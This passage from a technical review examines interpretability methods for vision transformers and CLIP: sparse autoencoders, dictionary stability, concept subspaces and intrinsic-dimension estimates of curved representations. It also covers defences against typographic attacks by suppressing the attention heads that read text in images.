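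Nalagatla also found that the signs of different coordinates are almost independent, sharing an average of 0.001 bits of information per pair in both vision models. This does not rule out polysemy either, because the polysemous neurons in the earlier example, which carry *a + b* and *a − b*, can be uncorrelated, or even independent if the strengths are Gaussian.

Reading several coordinates together worked better. The signs of fifty coordinates distinguished animals from other images with an AUC of 0.831 in DINOv2 and 0.977 in ViT-Base. Such a combination can work even if every coordinate is polysemous, as long as their other meanings differ. In the language models that Nalagatla studied, features shared many coordinates, and reversing the signs for one feature partly reversed others. The study did not run these interventions on vision transformers, so it shows that their signs carry information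 but not that the models use it.

*VisionLogic* counts how many classes use a given signed coordinate. For each image, it finds the smallest set of top-ranked coordinates before the classifier that reproduces the model's prediction. The median set size was three for ViT-B/16 and seven for Swin. One positive coordinate in Swin belonged to this set for at least 1% of the images in each of 327 classes, and one in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, did so for 534 classes. A coordinate used this widely could represent one general property, such as a texture, but its sign alone cannot identify the class.

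## Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, and concepts as subspaces

PCA's axes must be perpendicular and cannot outnumber the dimensions. It failed in the earlier examples because it could not align an axis with each of two concepts 60 degrees apart, or with each of three concepts in a plane. A learned dictionary of directions can drop both restrictions, but it then needs some other constraint, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

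### One problem with different constraints

Let each row of a matrix *A* hold the *d* activations for one image. Dictionary methods look for two smaller pieces whose product is close to *A*:

$$\min_{Z,\,D} \; \|A - ZD\|^2$$

Each of the *k* rows of *D* is a dictionary entry, and each row of the codes *Z* gives the amount of every entry in one image. The methods differ in the constraints they place on *Z* and *D*.

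| Method | Codes | Dictionary entries | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Any values | Perpendicular, length one | At most *d* |
| k-means | A single 1, otherwise 0 | Centres of clusters | Any |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative values | No negative values | Any, usually fewer than *d* |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mostly 0, calculated by a learned encoder | Any directions | Usually many more than *d* |

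k-means allows overlapping directions, but it gives each image only one entry, so it has to file a photograph of a car in the snow under one concept or the other. NMF allows mixtures. It needs activations without negative values, such as those that follow a ReLU in a convolutional network. The residual stream of a vision transformer has values of both signs, so one would first have to relax the constraint on the dictionary. Several concept-discovery tools for convolutional networks use k-means or NMF. Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, notes that they are all special cases of dictionary learning in which each concept is a single direction.

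Requiring non-negative codes does not by itself guarantee the right directions. Suppose snow and wheels lie along $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$, with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ that are never negative. A dictionary of these two directions rebuilds every image exactly, but so does a dictionary of the neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose first code is $a_1 + a_2/2$ and therefore mixes the concepts. A penalty on the sum of the codes favors the correct dictionary. For an image with only wheels, at strength 1, the codes sum to 1 with the concept directions and to 1.37 with the neuron axes.

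The same penalty helps when three concepts lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) then give the same activations, and (1, 1, 0) are the smallest non-negative strengths that do. If the dictionary is known, choosing the smallest non-negative strengths recovers the true ones whenever at least one concept is absent. If all three are present, with strengths of (2, 1, 1) for example, this rule wrongly returns (1, 0, 0). Sparsity therefore makes superposition tractable only if images contain few of the concepts.

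### The linear and non-linear parts of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder does not solve for the best codes of each image. It estimates them in one step with an encoder, then rebuilds the activation vector *v* with a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(E(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here *E* is a matrix of reading directions, $d_j$ are the dictionary entries, *b* is a constant vector and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. In the simplest version $\sigma$ is ReLU, and training minimises

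$$\|v - \hat{v}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest codes.

The decoder is linear apart from the constant, so doubling a code doubles what that entry adds. Sparse autoencoders rely on the linear representation hypothesis in this sense. The encoder is not linear, so encoding two concepts together can differ from the sum of encoding them separately. Suppose the encoder's reading directions are the same three directions at 120 degrees, and *b* is zero. For an image with only the first concept, the dot products are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns them into the correct codes (1, 0, 0). For an image with the first two concepts, the dot products are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the codes are (0.5, 0.5, 0), half of what they should be.

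A sparse autoencoder can also read a concept along one direction and write it along another, because *E* and the dictionary are separate. This is necessary when concepts overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP ViT-L/14 with 336-by-336-pixel inputs. They trained on the class token's activations for ImageNet images, taken after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 and after the final projection. The dictionaries had between 1 and 64 times as many entries as the layer had dimensions, with about 20 active per image. Some had a nested "Matryoshka" design, in which the first few entries must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on.

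To measure monosemanticity, they computed the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

where $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images in DINOv2. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A unit that is silent on most images would then score close to zero, so the published scores presumably use the weighted average that the text describes.

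The table gives the scores for the final projection with Matryoshka dictionaries. The last row is the share of variance that the dictionary rebuilds.

| | Raw neurons | 768 entries | 3,072 entries | 12,288 entries | 49,152 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Variance rebuilt | 100% | 66.8% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

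The best dictionary entries are very consistent, but the average entry is not, and average consistency falls once the dictionary becomes very large. Even in a dictionary of 768 entries, which has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, about 90% of entries scored higher than the raw neurons. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself separates concepts, even without extra directions.

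The comparison with raw neurons is less informative than it looks, because the score hardly distinguishes one raw neuron from another. They averaged 0.0135 in all five places, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. The rescaling is probably the cause. A raw neuron takes positive and negative values, so rescaling puts an ordinary image near the middle of the range, not at zero. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 pictures of parrots and 0.5 on 50,000 other images. Pairs of parrots then carry less than a thousandth of a percent of the total weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. An entry that is exactly zero on most images avoids this problem because those images carry no weight. Principal components would have the same problem as raw neurons, but Pach and colleagues did not test them. They leave comparisons with other forms of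 dictionary learning to future work.

A score of 1.00 also needs careful interpretation. It requires images that DINOv2 encodes almost identically, so an entry that responds to two near-duplicate photographs could reach it.

A user study provides better evidence that the score matches human judgment. For 1,000 pairs of units, participants compared the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly and chose the more focused set. The majority agreed with the score in 56% of pairs with nearly equal scores and in more than 90% of the pairs whose scores differed most. The blind ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, which did not use this score, also favoured sparse autoencoder features over neurons.

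Sparser dictionaries have clearer features but reconstruct the layer's activations less accurately. With at most one active entry per image, the average score was 0.37, but the dictionary reconstructed only 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active entries, the score fell to 0.07 and the reconstructed variance rose to 74.9%.

Pach and colleagues also tested the effect of changing single entries. They trained a dictionary on individual tokens at layer 22 and attached it to the CLIP encoder of LLaVA. When they raised an entry for pencils and asked for a love poem, the poem turned to pencils, although the input image was blank. Lowering entries for knives and laptops removed those objects from descriptions of photographs. In a larger test, they raised each of 1,000 entries in turn and asked LLaVA to name the image in one word. The average similarity between that word and the images that activate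 the entry most strongly rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct class names scored 0.283 and random ones 0.185. Many entries therefore influence the output in the way their images suggest, but raising an entry far above its usual level doesn't show what it does at that usual level.

### Finding the heads that read text

CLIP recognizes text in images, so it may classify a picture of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" is written over it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. In two studies from 2026, one research group looked for the attention heads responsible and suppressed them. Only one of the studies used a learned dictionary.

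Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replace the dictionary with random directions, 16 for each dimension of a head's internal space. For a direction *u*, let $V_i = \langle v_i, u \rangle$ be the amount that token *i* offers the head, and let $F = \sum_i \alpha_i V_i$ be the amount that reaches the class token. The effect of slightly raising the attention score $s_i$ of token *i*, before the weights are made to sum to one, is

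$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\,(V_i - F)$$

This is positive if the head attends to the token and the token has more of *u* than the weighted average. Liu and colleagues add text to a known part of unlabelled images and calculate how much of the positive effect comes from the patches with text. They average the result over directions and images to give each head a score, and mark the heads whose scores stand out from the rest of their layer. In those heads, they redirect all the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself.

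*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* trains a separate sparse encoder for each head, with 16 times as many entries as the head has dimensions. A joint decoder predicts the output of the whole attention layer. Since every entry belongs to one head, the images that activate it most strongly show what that head responds to. Entries for objects respond to pictures that look alike, while entries for text respond to product labels, watermarks and signs in otherwise unrelated pictures. The study therefore selects heads either by the same text score as before or by low clarity, where clarity is the average similarity of the images that activate an entry most strongly.

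The table gives the average change in zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, over five OpenCLIP models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Each study has its own unmodified baseline.

| Test images | Random directions | Dictionary, text score | Dictionary, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (mixed real and artificial attacks) | +16.5 | +15.7 | +14.8 |
| Disentangling (sticky notes on objects) | +27.3 | +30.2 | +36.8 |
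| PAINT (sticky notes on objects) | +20.0 | +16.5 | +15.8 |
| ImageNet photographs edited to include text | +19.3 | +19.0 | +17.6 |

The largest gain for a single model was 36.1 points with random directions and 46.9 with a dictionary. The two sticky-note sets contain fewer than 200 images each, so their results are less certain. On ordinary photographs, the average loss in the dictionary study was 0.4 points with the text score and 1.0 with clarity, but ViT-bigG/14 lost about 3 points with clarity. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large reduced this loss to 0.4 points while keeping much of the benefit.

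These gains show that some late heads carry much of the influence of written text, but not that a learned dictionary is needed to find them. Random directions did about as well on three of the four sets, even though few of them can lie close to any particular concept. In a head with 64 dimensions, the best of 1,024 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with a given direction. The method works because it averages over all the directions, so its score describes the head as a whole.

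The dictionary study supports this with a comparison of how well several methods ranked heads by the benefit of suppressing each one alone. In ViT-B/16, the text score had a rank correlation of 0.569 with that benefit when it used separate dictionaries for each head, and 0.576 when it used one undivided dictionary of the same size. A similar ratio calculated without any dictionary reached 0.654. The undivided dictionary also reconstructed the activations more accurately. The separate dictionaries improved only the clarity score, which reached 0.712 with them and 0.494 without them. The practical argument for separate dictionaries is that this score needs no added text.

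The identified heads respond more to the look of writing than to words. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking as real text, with a rank correlation of 0.978. Solid and blank borders also produced useful rankings in that model, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders generally. In ViT-H/14, shapes other than writing did not produce useful rankings.

Both studies suppress the patch information in a whole head, so if the head also handles something unrelated to text, they remove that too. The small drop in performance on ordinary photographs shows only that classifying them does not depend much on what was removed. Removing single dictionary entries would test whether text can be separated from a head's other concepts.

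The benefit was much smaller in models that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues removed the selected heads from the image encoders of seven such models and asked the models about pictures that contained misleading text. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and by at most 0.2 points in the InternVL3.5 models.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

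Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, and two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. When they paired the entries of two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity between matched entries was about 0.5, even with more than 250 million training tokens. Classical dictionary methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately at the same sparsity.

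An average cosine similarity of 0.5 could mean that every entry is 60 degrees from its match, or that half the entries match perfectly and the other half not at all. In the second case, one could keep the entries that recur and distrust the rest. Either way, a single run is weak evidence that the model uses a particular direction.

To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues restrict each entry to a weighted average of real activations. They report that the resulting dictionaries are about as stable as the classical ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes this. In the original experiments, every run of the restricted version began from the same k-means solution, so the initial dictionaries were identical. When the later study removed this shared starting point, the restriction gave no advantage in its setting. Agreement between trained dictionaries suggests that the data determine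 the dictionary only if training drew different starts towards the same solution, not if the dictionaries stayed close to a common start.

A stable dictionary can still be wrong. In the example of two equally strong concepts 60 degrees apart, PCA returns the same two blends of them on every large sample. Instability is a reason to doubt individual entries, but comparing methods by stability alone would favor some that consistently return the wrong directions.

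### Features that fail to fire

A second objection concerns concepts that contain other concepts. A sparse autoencoder feature that looks monosemantic may fail to activate where it should because a narrower feature has absorbed it. *From Weights to Concepts* cites this as a weakness of sparse autoencoders but does not test it on CLIP.

The sparsity constraint can lead a dictionary to combine concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents "dog" along $f_1$ and the spots of a Dalmatian along a perpendicular direction $f_2$, and spots of this kind appear only on Dalmatians. A Dalmatian is then $f_1 + f_2$. If the dictionary contains the two true directions, reconstructing a Dalmatian takes two active entries, with codes that sum to 2. If it instead contains "dog" and a combined entry along $f_1 + f_2$, reconstruction takes only one, with a code of 1.41. Training therefore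 favors the second dictionary, in which the "dog" entry responds to every dog except Dalmatians.

The monosemanticity score cannot detect this failure because it depends on the images that activate an entry, and a "dog" entry with a gap still activates only on dogs. Finding the gap requires counting the labelled dog images that do not activate the entry.

Matryoshka dictionaries may solve this problem. If "dog" is in the first group of entries and the combined entry is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct Dalmatians without the combined entry, so "dog" must fire. The first group's code stays the same when later groups are added, which leaves only the spots for another entry to represent.

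Pach and colleagues looked for such a hierarchy with iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs sorted by biological classification. They set the sizes of the nested groups to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each entry, they measured how far down the classification the images that activated it most strongly still shared a category. The average depth was 3.33 for the first group, 2.92 for the second and 4.06 for the last. Later entries were somewhat more specific, but the trend was weak and uneven. The test did not measure whether general entries respond to all their narrower cases, so it doesn't show whether absorption occurred. The nested design explained about 2 or 3 percentage points less variance than the ordinary one at the same size.

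### A concept with several directions

The idea of absorption depends on "dog" having one correct direction, but some concepts may need more. Puścian's example is "car", which includes SUVs, sports cars and ambulances. Suppose the three kinds are equally common, and their activations have equal length and lie in one plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees from a fixed axis. Every direction in the plane then captures exactly half of the total squared length, so no single direction is best for the whole set. The middle direction, for example, captures all of the squared length of its own kind but only 25% of that of the other two. A dictionary with three entries captures every kind but has no single entry for "car", whereas the plane contains all three kinds.

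*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace of any dimension, the last of four increasingly general definitions. The first identifies each concept with a single neuron. The second uses perpendicular directions, which PCA finds, and the third allows directions at any angle to each other. The fourth allows subspaces at any angle and includes the other three as special cases.

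Their method first groups the activation vectors from different places in the images. It uses sparse subspace clustering, which rebuilds each vector from as few of the other vectors as possible:

$$\min_{C} \|C\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XC, \quad C_{ii} = 0$$

Here the columns of *X* are the vectors, and the entries of *C* are the weights for rebuilding each vector from the others. The second condition prevents a vector from being used to rebuild itself. A vector can be rebuilt from two others in the same plane, but rebuilding it from vectors outside the plane would usually take more. The method links vectors that help rebuild each other and splits the resulting network into clusters. PCA within each cluster then gives axes for the subspace, and a standard estimate of intrinsic dimension determines how many to keep.

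Whether this would find "car" depends on how the kinds vary. If cars fill the plane, with intermediate types between the three, then two cars of different kinds can rebuild a third, and the links connect all the cars. If each kind lies exactly on its own line, the sparsest way to rebuild an SUV is from one other SUV. The method would then return three separate lines, much as an ordinary dictionary would.

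### Measuring how much the subspaces cover

Vielhaben and colleagues work at the last hidden layer, where only averaging and a linear classifier follow. The concept subspaces, together with everything perpendicular to all of them, span the whole space, so each activation vector splits into one part per concept, $\phi = \sum_l \phi^l$, and a remainder. The subspaces can lie at any angle, as long as they don't share directions. Multiplying each part by the classifier's weights *w* for a class gives contributions $\phi^l \cdot w$ that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. To measure how much of the classifier the concepts cover, they use

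$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\|w^\perp\|^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $w^\perp$ is the part of the weights that lies outside every concept.

They compared methods on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet50 trained by an improved procedure. Their method needed 4.8 concepts per class on average to reach a coverage of one half, while PCA needed 146.7 directions. But the subspaces had an average of 44.2 dimensions each, or roughly 212 in total, which is more than PCA used. The explanation is shorter only if each subspace really is one concept, and a subspace of that size could contain many unrelated concepts.

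The images give some reason to treat the subspaces as units. In photographs of golden retrievers, the subspaces separated the head from the fur, whereas PCA assigned nearly everything relevant to one component. Vielhaben and colleagues also removed the image regions of one concept at a time, starting with the most relevant. With PCA, accuracy fell after the first removal and then hardly changed, but it kept falling when they used subspaces that could meet at any angle. Forcing the subspaces to be perpendicular brought back the PCA pattern, which suggests that the angle matters as well as the number of dimensions.

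For the class "beach wagon", a type of estate car, the five concepts in a standard ResNet50 roughly matched the body, windows, roof, wheels and street. In Swin, a vision transformer, some concepts covered broader views of the car. The concepts are parts and views rather than kinds of car because the method grouped small regions from photographs of one class. The experiment therefore shows that a model's representation of a car can be divided into subspaces, but it does not test the claim that SUVs, sports cars and ambulances share a subspace.

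Puścian applied the method to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, using 5,000 image patches and six concepts for each of seven types of object. Some subspaces matched recognisable things, such as a dog, a leash or a horse's face. The results for vehicles were less clear. In a photograph of a cyclist, one subspace covered the bicycle, but a classifier trained to find vehicles relied mainly on a different subspace, which covered the rider and the ground. Puścian also found subspaces in the text encoder and checked whether they were active for the same examples as the image subspaces. The correlation was 0.86 for clothing but −0.47 for vehicles. These are early results from a set of slides, which list sensitivity to noise and mixed concepts among the unsolved problems.

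Subspaces also have no boundaries. If a subspace contains the vector for a sports car, it contains the opposite of that vector and a version a thousand times longer, though photographs may never produce either. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that subspaces are general enough for the last layer, because a linear classifier can't use anything more complicated. They suggest that concepts could be curved sets in earlier layers, which are followed by non-linear operations.

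## Curved activations in the later heads

Principal components, text directions, dictionary entries and subspaces are all straight or flat, but a concept can also vary along a curve. Hue, for example, runs from red through green and blue back to red. Basile and colleagues concluded from estimates of intrinsic dimension that the outputs of late heads lie on curved sets. If they are right, some principal components may look polysemous even though the head represents a single concept.

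### How PCA splits one curve into many components

Suppose a head represents the hue $\theta$ as a point on a circle, $x(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. One number determines the position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but the circle spans two linear dimensions. If all hues are equally common, the variance is 1/2 along every direction in the plane, so PCA needs two components and its choice of axes is arbitrary.

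Neither component represents hue by itself. If the first is $\cos\theta$, yellow (60°) and magenta (300°) both have a coordinate of 0.5, and only the second component distinguishes them. Setting the second component's weight to zero, as ResiDual can, would merge the two colours.

A curve can also take up many more dimensions. Suppose the head represents hue with *k* harmonics of equal size:

$$x(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \dots, \cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$$

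This is still a closed curve with one intrinsic dimension. The 2*k* coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/(2*k*), so PCA needs 2*k* components. With three harmonics, one valid component is $\cos 3\theta$, which is highest for red, green and blue and lowest for yellow, cyan and magenta. Someone who looked at the images that score highest on this component would probably call it polysemous. With 32 harmonics, hue alone would fill all 64 dimensions of a head in ViT-Large.

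*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) explains why such curves are likely. A manifold is a set that looks flat at close range, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. The paper models neurons that each respond most strongly to a particular orientation. These responses are not linear in the angle, so rotating an object moves the activations around a closed curve, or "ring manifold", that spans more than one linear dimension.

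### The TwoNN estimator

Detecting a gap between intrinsic and linear dimension requires an estimate of intrinsic dimension that does not depend on the overall shape of the data. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

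The method relies on how volume grows with distance. Suppose the points are evenly spread at close range and the second neighbour is at distance $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of that radius. In *d* dimensions, a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of $\mu$ has a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume, so

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}$$

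The density of the points cancels out of the ratio, which tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. Its median is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that estimates *d* as $\log 2 / \log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the median ratio.

The full procedure sorts all the ratios, calculates the share $F(\mu)$ of ratios up to each value, and plots $-\log(1 - F(\mu))$ against $\log \mu$. The points should lie near a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can distort the slope. On a heavy-tailed set of points in 20 dimensions, leaving them out changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

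TwoNN estimated an intrinsic dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found TwoNN to be a top performer among estimators that treat the data as locally flat.

TwoNN relies on close neighbours, which are hard to find in many dimensions. If 80,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the point nearest the centre is typically more than halfway to the edge. At such distances, TwoNN can't distinguish local structure from the overall shape.

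### Linear and non-linear dimension by layer

Basile and colleagues applied both kinds of estimate to the head contributions in the five ViT-Large models described earlier, using their 80,000 ImageNet images, balanced across classes. Their linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of a head's variance, and their non-linear estimate comes from TwoNN. If the data filled a flat space evenly, the two estimates would be about the same.

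The linear count and the TwoNN estimate were similar in the early layers. The linear count kept rising towards the output, while TwoNN rose through the first half of the network and fell in the last few layers. The first component's share fell from about half to about a tenth. Basile and colleagues base their claim about curvature on the widening gap between the two estimates, and consider the early heads close to linear.

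They also measured the MLPs. The table gives the first and last layers and the highest TwoNN estimate in any layer.

| Model | PCA, first layer | PCA, last layer | TwoNN, first layer | TwoNN, highest | TwoNN, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 6 | 474 | 9.0 | 31.3 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 8 | 533 | 12.6 | 36.0 | 19.5 |
| DINOv2 | 12 | 917 | 10.3 | 25.3 | 15.4 |
| Supervised ViT | 31 | 922 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 19.1 |
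| BLIP | 27 | 184 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 16.0 |

The MLPs show much the same pattern, except in BLIP, where the linear count drops from 199 to 41 between layers 16 and 19 before recovering. A set can't have more intrinsic dimensions than the flat space that contains it, yet OpenCLIP's first MLP (first row) has a linear count of 6 and a TwoNN estimate of 9. Either the TwoNN estimate is too high or it reflects some of the 1% of variance that the linear count leaves out. The ratio of the two estimates therefore doesn't measure curvature alone.

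In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found the same rise and fall of the non-linear estimate in trained networks, but not in untrained networks or networks trained on random labels. The pattern also disappeared when they used linear estimates or artificially linearised the representations. They concluded that networks which generalise produce low-dimensional manifolds that are "not necessarily flat". This is more cautious than the claim that late heads are curved. Basile and colleagues do not report a similar test on linearised head contributions.

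### Explanations that do not need curvature

Sparse combinations of straight directions can produce the same gap. Suppose a head has 64 perpendicular concept directions, and each image contains exactly two of the concepts, with strengths between 1 and 2. There are 2,016 possible pairs, so 80,000 images give about 40 per pair. The activations for each pair lie in one plane, and so do their nearest neighbours, so TwoNN returns a value close to 2. PCA takes 63 components to reach 99% of the variance because the images together use every direction. The ratio of the PCA dimension to the TwoNN dimension is therefore above 30, even though the activations for each pair are flat.

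Clusters would have a similar effect. If a late head writes nearly the same vector for all images of a class, TwoNN measures only the variation within classes, while PCA also counts the directions that separate them. Basile and colleagues describe the MLPs as showing strong superposition of concepts, an explanation in terms of straight directions.

Small variations in many directions can also inflate the linear count. Suppose 10 directions share 98% of a head's variance equally and the other 54 share the remaining 2% equally. The first 10 principal components fall one percentage point short of the threshold, and reaching it takes another 27, for a total of 37. TwoNN's estimate would be much closer to 10, because the minor directions add little to the distances between neighbours.

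This second effect probably explains only part of the gap. In OpenCLIP, ResiDual needed about 34 components per head, on average over all layers, to explain just 90% of the variance. Small variations can also raise the TwoNN estimate if there are enough points. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to 50,000 points on a plane. The estimate was 2 for samples of about 1,000 points but rose for larger samples, where neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter.

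Measured dimension can also rise with depth while the true dimension stays the same. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a manifold with one coordinate stretched by a large factor, which makes it look one-dimensional. If later layers undo the stretch, the measured dimension rises. Early heads in vision transformers have one dominant component, so this effect could explain some of the initial rise in both estimates.

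### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A linear measure without a cut-off, such as the participation ratio, would show how much the small variations matter. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with 10 main directions, it is 10.4, while the 99% rule gives 37. It rises to about 63 in the example with pairs of concepts. However, it can't distinguish sparse combinations from a curve, since a curve with *k* equal harmonics has a participation ratio of 2*k*.

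Local PCA could make that distinction. For each image, one would run PCA on its nearest neighbours only, which gives a small flat patch, and then compare the orientations of the patches:

- If a flat set only has small variations in extra directions, all the patches have nearly the same orientation.
- With sparse combinations, images of the same concepts have the same orientation, and it changes abruptly when a different concept appears.
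- On a curved manifold, the orientation turns gradually. Patches 10° apart on a circle differ by 10°.

*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) estimates the curvature of representations in convolutional networks and reports that it is high, as Ansuini and colleagues had conjectured. Measuring curvature the same way in the heads of a vision transformer would directly test the claim in ResiDual, though sparse neighbourhoods would make this difficult.

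*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) measures a different kind of curvature. It moves an input image in small equal steps and records how much the output changes direction at each step. These changes in direction were large in ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, across 1,000 input directions from each of 10 images. This shows that the output responds non-linearly to changes in the pixels, but not that concepts lie on curves, because a winding path can run through a flat set.

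Changing one property of an image at a time avoids the need for close neighbours. For example, one could render the same object in many hues and record a head's contribution for each image. The contributions would lie on a line if only the strength of one direction changed, but would form a closed loop if the head represented hue as a circle.

### Hues, curves and lighting

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 hues spaced equally around the colour wheel. The average activation vectors for each hue formed a continuous manifold with the topology of a circle.

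The similarity between two hues had a "Mexican hat" profile as they moved apart, with ripples at larger distances. Several harmonics would produce such ripples. With three of equal size, the similarity falls to −0.33 at 90°, returns to 0 at 120° and is −0.33 again at 180°. The loop may come partly from the images, because fully saturated hues already form a closed loop of red, green and blue pixel values.

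The orientation of curved lines is a second example. Kim and colleagues found features in the second layer of a vision transformer that each responded to curves at a specific angle and together covered the full range of angles. A sparse dictionary would divide a circular representation this way, with each entry covering one section. Each entry would look monosemantic, but none would represent orientation as a whole. These features come from an early layer, where Basile and colleagues found that heads are nearly linear, so a dimension estimate for a whole head could miss individual curved concepts.

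In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such concepts whole. They assume an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional manifolds. Their block-sparse featurizers resemble sparse autoencoders, but each dictionary entry is a block of *b* directions instead of a single direction. In two of the three versions, only the *k* blocks with the largest codes stay active. The length of a block's code gives the strength of the concept, and the code's position within the block shows which variant of the concept is present.

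Researchers tested the curve detectors of InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features each covered a narrow range of orientations, while a single block of 16 directions covered all orientations. As the researchers rotated a synthetic curve, the block's output traced a closed loop. The loop's first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic repeats every 180°, which may explain why some curve detectors respond equally to a curve and its opposite. This is close to the example with *k* harmonics, but here the harmonics have unequal variance. PCA would therefore rank the pairs of components correctly, but it would still return at least six components for one concept.

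In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when they had up to 16 available. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which divides the total squared size of the codes by their squared size along the strongest direction. This measure can understate the number of dimensions a block uses when its harmonics differ in size. If each harmonic in the InceptionV1 block is spread evenly over its two directions, the block's stable rank is about 3.4, although it uses at least six dimensions. A stable rank above 1 also doesn't establish curvature, because codes spread over a flat plane have one too.

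To test lighting, they rendered 12 objects while moving a simulated sun and searched for blocks whose output changed with it. One block followed the brightness of the scene and another followed the amount of cast shadow, regardless of the object. Some match was likely because they chose blocks that responded to lighting, but a consistent response across 12 objects is harder to explain by selection alone. The result shows that the model represents lighting separately from objects. It is weaker evidence that the activations are curved, because a single number, the length of the first block's code, was enough to follow brightness.

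### Kernel PCA and other non-linear methods

Kernel PCA is the most direct non-linear extension of PCA. It replaces the dot product between each pair of activation vectors with a similarity function, such as one that decreases with distance, and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. This is equivalent to running PCA after a non-linear transformation. It can separate two concentric rings, which is impossible using any single direction in the original space.

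However, kernel PCA would not recover hue from a circle. If hues are evenly spaced and similarity depends only on distance, its eigenvectors are again the harmonics $\cos \omega\theta$ and $\sin \omega\theta$. Its components also do not correspond to directions in activation space, so one cannot name them with text or remove them as simply as ordinary components. For 80,000 images, the similarity matrix would have 6.4 billion entries.

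Fel and colleagues raise a more general objection to methods that look for one manifold. Suppose a head adds a point on a hue circle to a point on an orientation circle. The sums form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and a method that recovers the torus has not separated the two circles. Clustering methods, including those with kernels, are limited like k-means to putting each activation in only one group. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) defines a concept in a vision transformer as a manifold, represented by a cloud of feature vectors, and treats each connected component of the representation as a concept. This allows curved concepts, but two concepts that the model adds together would not form separate components.

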